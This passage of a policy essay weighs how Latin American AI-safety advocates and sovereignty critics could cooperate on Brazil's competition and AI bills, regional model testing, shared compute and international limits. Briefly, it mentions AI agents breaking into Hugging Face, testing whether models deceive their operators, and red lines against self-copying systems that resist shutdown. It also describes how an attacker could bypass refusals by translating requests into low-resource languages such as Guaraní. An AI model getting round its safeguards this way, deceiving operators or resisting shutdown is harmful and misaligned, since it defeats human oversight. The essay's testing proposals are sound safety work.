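Safety advocates would gain indirectly, since a country that trusts its access to foreign AI has less reason to join the race to build its own. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia, China and Europe together spent tens of billions of dollars building their own satellite navigation systems, even though Europe had been allied with Washington for decades. A guarantee of access would therefore be useful,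 but a promise might not be enough, since the Europeans built Galileo despite plenty of American assurances.

Many safety advocates would object that a government must be able to stop a dangerous model at once, and that ninety days' notice could allow ninety days of misuse. The guarantee could therefore cover continued service but not access to the newest model, since a tax ministry can work for three months with last year's version. Sovereignty critics would worry more about what a government had to concede for the guarantee. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership with the United States. A Chilean minister who won a guarantee on those terms might end up with less freedom to act than before.

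As far as is known, Chile has no guarantee that it would receive the notice Amigo recommends, and practice may be moving in the opposite direction. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the US government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

### Competition law and the state as a customer

On 3 December 2026 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed PL 4675, a bill on competition in digital markets. According to the Chamber's *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, the bill creates a unit in Cade, the competition authority, to prepare cases for imposing special duties on companies of "systemic relevance". Cade's tribunal would still make the final decisions. One possible duty is interoperability, which means letting other companies' systems exchange data with one's own and use that data.

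Deputies rejected amendments that would have required a prior conviction before Cade could designate a company, or given Congress the final decision. They also rejected an attempt by the left-wing party PSOL to stop companies charging for interoperability. Sovereignty critics have reason to regret that vote, because the right to connect to a rival's system is of little use if the company a customer is leaving can set a high fee.

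The government designed the bill with online shopping, payments, advertising, social networks and phone operating systems in mind, but it could still matter for AI because a company that controls a phone's operating system can favour its own assistant. The bill now goes to the Senate. Two days before the deputies voted, Mann (2026) reported in *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* that trade pressure from the United States was growing. Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala would probably find such a law even harder to pass, if Halperín is right about what they conceded in their trade agreements.

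A rule that lets customers move between existing suppliers would add much less to the AI race than a subsidy for a new frontier developer, because it does not create another competitor. Safety advocates might still worry about haste, since the rule does put some pressure on existing developers, who might respond by releasing new features sooner.

Under its procurement rules, a ministry can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't show its safety tests, report accidents or let an independent auditor examine the system. Arias Rivera makes the sovereignty case for such conditions in an article on Colombia's armed forces, *Qué debe aprender Colombia de Brasil en materia de soberanía tecnológica* (2026). He imagines a border command centre where a program analyses radar and satellite images and suggests an attack within seconds. The program runs on a foreign company's servers, and no Colombian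 judge can review how it reaches its decisions. He argues that a law requiring human control over weapons has no effect if the army buys the system as a closed package.

This is very close to safety researchers' fear of hidden loyalties in military AI. Arias Rivera's remedy is a national industry. Colombia already builds patrol boats and training aircraft, and he wants it to learn to develop and inspect the software inside them. A safety advocate would support the inspection but might doubt that a Colombian system would be safer if a Colombian president wanted to misuse it. Inspection rights are also cheaper than an industry. Suppliers may all refuse to grant them to a small army, but several governments could buy together and insist on the same clause.

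### What Brazil's AI bill would require

Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338, goes further than other Latin American proposals in putting duties on powerful general-purpose models. It sorts AI systems by risk, includes a safety section with duties to document and evaluate systems, and sets out a method for assessing their effects on people. *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* (Levy Daniel, 2025) describes it as an exception among the region's bills, most of which state principles without explaining how to apply them.

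The bill sets extra requirements for general-purpose models based on "systemic risk", which DataGuidance, a legal information service, summarises as possible harmful effects with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. The EU instead bases its classification on what a model can do, and presumes systemic risk once the developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it.

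The two definitions could give opposite results for the same model. By Florez's formula, Meta and the Latin American team together used about 6.4 × 10^24 operations on LatamGPT, which is below the European threshold. But if schools across Brazil relied on it and it often gave wrong answers about pupils, a Brazilian regulator could call the risk systemic. A new model that was very good at hacking would probably cross the European threshold as soon as its training ended, however few Brazilians used it. Brazilian officials would have to argue that it threatened fundamental rights before calling its risk systemic. They could probably make that case, because an attack that closed a hospital would endanger lives, but the company's lawyers could dispute it.

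Both groups would gain from the duty to report serious incidents. If AI agents broke into a Brazilian company as they broke into Hugging Face, the victim and the developer might both have to report to Brazilian authorities, who could combine the two accounts. Sovereignty critics would get information that now stays with foreign suppliers, and safety advocates would get a record of accidents and near misses.

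Safety advocates would still think the bill covers too little. Like the region's other bills, it omits loss of control, and its closest provision to addressing catastrophic risk is a ban on autonomous weapons. They might also object to a concession that sovereignty critics would like. According to the English translation published by the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024), regulators may create simplified regimes with more flexible obligations to promote national technological development. This could spare a small Brazilian developer a good deal of paperwork, but exempting it from reporting accidents would be a mistake, since a local model used in a clinic can hurt patients just as a foreign one can.

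The bill would also make AI developers pay rights holders, as Caldero (2026) explains in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. Critics of data colonialism would welcome at least the principle of payment. Safety advocates have no particular stake in copyright, but the payment requirement may delay the bill by giving developers a financial reason to resist all of it.

Delays are already a problem for the bill. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber the following March, according to the Senado Federal. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed to a vote on 27 May 2026, but political deadlock and the approaching elections prevented it, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). In June, Motta made the vote depend on an understanding with the Senate, and in July, Startupi's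 *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a postponement until after the October elections. According to Caldero, the bill was still in the Chamber in early November.

If the deputies approve the AI bill with significant changes, the senators must vote on it again, according to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*. Only the executive may propose new administrative bodies, so in December 2025 the government sent Congress a companion bill to create the regulatory system and put the data protection authority, ANPD, in charge of coordinating it. Congress must combine the two bills. The 2025 digital markets bill has overtaken the 2023 AI bill, which suggests that deputies find it easier to agree on competition than on duties for AI.

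### Testing in the region's own languages

A regional testing body would be the most natural joint project, and Brazilian researchers have already shown the kind of work it could do. MiJaBench, a bilingual test from Goiás, has 44,000 prompts that invite abuse of 16 minority groups. The researchers gave the prompts to twelve models and collected 528,000 answers. A single model's rate of resisting these prompts varied by up to 33% depending only on the group under attack. The gaps were wider in larger models, so developers cannot expect growth in model size to solve the problem.

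Sovereignty critics can use this as evidence that foreign companies protect some people better than others. Safety advocates can draw the more general lesson that a model may have learned to refuse particular phrases without learning the principle behind the refusal. If so, its good behaviour in one test is weaker evidence than it seems of how it will handle requests its developer did not foresee.

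Studies in many languages have found that AI models' safeguards weaken when users write in languages with little training text, or mix two languages. Suppose a model refuses 98% of requests for help with an attack in English but only 80% in Guaraní. An attacker in any country could use a translation program to make the request in Guaraní. A tester in Asunción who found the gap would therefore protect people well outside Paraguay, and the developer would have a reason to listen.

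CEBRI and the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio have proposed a Brazilian institute that could do such work and would look for useful applications as well as dangers. The proposed institute has no legal mandate or budget. PL 2338 could have provided both but does not. Brazil also announced at the Paris summit in 2025 that it would create a safety institute focused on environmental uses, which is quite different work from testing whether a model helps hackers.

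Some people who are not mainly worried about catastrophe also support regional AI safety institutes. Levy Daniel recommended them in 2025 because single countries lack the resources, and mentioned misleading answers in Spanish as one of the risks. Latin American organisations returned to the idea in *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (Globethics, 2026), their position paper for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that July. They want audit laboratories that recognise one another's results and work with the international network of AI safety institutes.

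Mutual recognition of test results would prevent much repeated work. If a laboratory in Montevideo had tested a model's Spanish, Costa Rica could accept the result and spend its own money testing how the model handled Costa Rican health records.

The two groups would probably disagree about what to test first. Many sovereignty critics would start with discrimination and local languages, while safety advocates would want to know whether a model can attack a network or deceive its operators. A laboratory could run both kinds of test, but the second needs scarcer experts and sometimes access to a version of the model without its safeguards, which a developer might refuse to give a small foreign laboratory. The laboratory would also need funding that neither group saw as compromising it. Ordinary tests are cheaper. At an assumed half a cent per answer, 528,000 answers would cost about $2,600,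 so the laboratory would spend most of its budget on staff.

### Shared computers

Globethics and its partners also want shared computing infrastructure that countries with little of their own could use. They propose financing it with regional public funds, development bank loans and contributions from frontier developers that profit from the region's data and markets.

Matching those developers is not a sensible aim. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars. Such a cluster also needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A national data centre also tends to shift a country's dependence rather than end it. In the Sovereign AI Index, about 70% of the national projects have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.

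Sovereignty critics would still gain a computing centre where engineers could run open-weight models without asking anyone's permission. Safety advocates would gain a place to run tests, provided the centre stayed too small to train a frontier model. A centre with 1,000 chips appears small enough, since at the speed in Florez's estimate it would have to run continuously for about twenty months to perform 10^26 operations.

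A centre with 1,000 chips may not look harmless for long. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued for three years, its chips could produce a model of the same quality in about four weeks. A limit on chips would then allow much more than intended, so the centre's charter should also require tests for dangerous abilities before anyone releases a model trained there. Some sovereignty critics would dislike such a rule, especially if foreign safety institutes wrote it.

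Members are also likely to quarrel over the host, which would probably be Brazil. A smaller country might feel that it had exchanged one powerful supplier for another. It would help to give each member reserved hours and a right to appeal if the host cut it off. A fixed levy on developers would be safer than donations or cloud credits, because a company could not withdraw it after an embarrassing test result. All this is still a proposal, and although the region has a new digital agenda, eLAC2028, it has no shared centre for AI.

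### Limits for the leading states too

Safety advocates who want limits on the most advanced AI need the United States and China to accept them, since most of the dangerous work would happen there. Sovereignty critics can insist on this for a different reason, which is that limits applied only to newcomers would make the present hierarchy permanent.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe COCOM, a group of Western governments that coordinated restrictions on the technology the Soviet bloc could buy during the Cold War. Sovereignty critics would reject this kind of arrangement because its members kept the technology themselves while restricting others' access to it. A similar agreement on AI might slow the spread of dangerous models, but it would do nothing to stop those who already had them from racing each other.

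A universal limit could instead cap training at a fixed amount, such as 10^27 operations. The leading developers would have to stop there, but a Brazilian university using a thousandth of that amount could continue. Sovereignty critics might then see the gap narrow. Safety advocates would need to be sure the ceiling was low enough, because close rivals take the greatest risks in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. If AI systems just under the ceiling were still dangerous, a treaty that brought several countries to the same level could increase the danger unless inspectors also checked their precautions.

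Inspection would limit every country's sovereignty, including Brazil's, since Brazil would have to open its own data centres. Critics might accept that if Brazilian inspectors could also enter data centres in Virginia.

The Latin American position paper calls for a binding international instrument with a monitoring body and regular reports from governments. The instrument would forbid countries from weakening their existing protections when they harmonise their rules. The paper also calls on states to prohibit some uses of AI outright, including lethal autonomous weapons, mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing based on profiling.

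That list overlaps with one from AI safety advocates. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, gives autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples of what an agreement could ban. It also suggests banning systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot switch off, neither of which is on the Latin American list. A joint text could include both lists, since they don't contradict each other.

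The obstacle is the US and Chinese governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set aside AI regulation when they met in late September 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The policies that Latin Americans could start on their own therefore fall far short of the one that many safety advocates consider most important.

| Policy | Who must agree | Likeliest quarrel | Position in late 2026 |
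|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and continuity | The supplier and its government | Emergency shutdowns; conditions attached | Requested, with no known guarantee |
| Competition and procurement | National legislatures and public buyers | Whether competition adds haste | Brazilian bill in the Senate |
| Duties on general-purpose models | National legislatures | Lighter rules for local firms; loss of control | PL 2338 still in the Chamber in early November |
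| Regional testing | A few universities or governments | What to test first; who pays | University tests and proposals |
| Shared compute | Several governments | Size, host and rules of use | Proposal |
| International limits | The United States and China | Level of the ceiling; inspections | Set aside by both presidents in September |

### Who has joined with whom

So far the two groups have produced more compatible texts than joint work. The Latin American position paper is the best example. It drew contributions from thirty organisations and academic institutions, and eighteen endorsed the final version. The endorsers include a Kichwa institute in Ecuador, the Universidad Austral in Argentina and a women's research centre in the Dominican Republic. No government signed, because the paper is addressed to governments. Neither AI Safety Brazil nor the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub endorsed it.

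The absence is striking because much of the paper would suit safety advocates. It calls for accountability rules for frontier systems and for agents that act with little supervision. It says the region gives priority to harms that have already happened, "without neglecting" the newer risks. Safety advocates might put the newer risks first but could still support most of the recommendations.

CENIA endorsed the paper, which says that trust should rest on independent verification rather than developers' assessments of themselves. CENIA could start applying this principle by having its own model, LatamGPT, independently tested, which it could do without anyone else's agreement.

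Safety advocates have looked for allies among the middle powers, states with diplomatic or economic influence that do not build frontier models. AI Safety Connect, an organisation that brings officials and researchers together, held a discussion on the subject during the India summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) lists speakers from the governments of Singapore and Malaysia, the OECD and the World Bank, but none from a Latin American government. The participants proposed shared incident reports and perhaps an international centre to respond to accidents, but they signed no agreement.

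Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, warned that even strong standards have no effect unless an agency can enforce them. The countries of South-East Asia have set up an AI Safety Network to build enforcement capacity together. The network is new and its members still have to sustain it, but Latin America has nothing comparable.

In the same discussion, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and an early investor in Anthropic, called for a slowdown in the race to superintelligence. A sovereignty critic might distrust him because of the investment. But he also said that investors now have little influence over the leading companies, which is a good argument for public rules regardless of his investment.

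*The AI Governance Void* (2026), written after the summit by the civil society organisation Global Partners Digital, recommends a short agenda for a middle-power coalition: red lines, transparency guidelines and standard incident reports. If Brazil passed PL 2338, other governments could adopt Brazil's incident reporting form. Incident reports are a good place for the two groups to start, since they don't have to agree first on whether discrimination or loss of control is the greater danger.

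Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that six countries joined, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not join, and with so few signatories, nearly all Latin American governments are also outside it. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. Latin American governments that joined could ask to receive the alerts, which would be more useful to them in practice than the declaration itself.

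The Global Call for AI Red Lines has a broader range of supporters but is even less binding. More than 200 prominent people, including the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, and over 70 organisations backed it at its launch. They asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left, governments have not done so. The call still gives Latin American diplomats a text that did not come from Washington or an AI company.

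The Catholic Church could reach far more people in the region than either group can. Pope Leo XIV, who spent many years in Peru, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October 2026 he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He added that many of the ethical principles are already known, and that people now need institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

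Both groups could support that, and a bishop in Bolivia can raise the subject without seeming to speak for Silicon Valley. But an encyclical is teaching, not an agreement with either group, and it does not settle who should control a frontier model. The Church's universities could contribute something more specific by testing models or training people to examine contracts.

Some safety funders have also taken up the critics' subject. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects to reduce the concentration of power caused by AI. That is about seven times LatamGPT's original budget, so even a small part could pay for serious work on foreign contracts or testing in Latin America. Given the distrust of foreign money, a grant would help cooperation more if a sovereignty organisation helped choose the research question and could publish the findings without the funder's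 approval.

Ministers from the region adopted declarations on AI in Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024, and seventeen countries adopted another in Cartagena. Levy Daniel warns that a new administration can drop such commitments and that nobody can enforce them. Governments also disagree about regulation. When she wrote, Brazil favoured it, while Argentina was avoiding it to attract investors.

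Universities and research centres are less exposed to elections, and they already have most of what a first joint project would need. Goiás has MiJaBench, a test in Portuguese, Buenos Aires has young safety researchers without a permanent laboratory, and CENIA has a regional model and a collection of Spanish text. They could produce a Spanish version of MiJaBench and use it to test LatamGPT and the foreign models that ministries buy. They could do this without first agreeing about extinction risk or who should own the servers.
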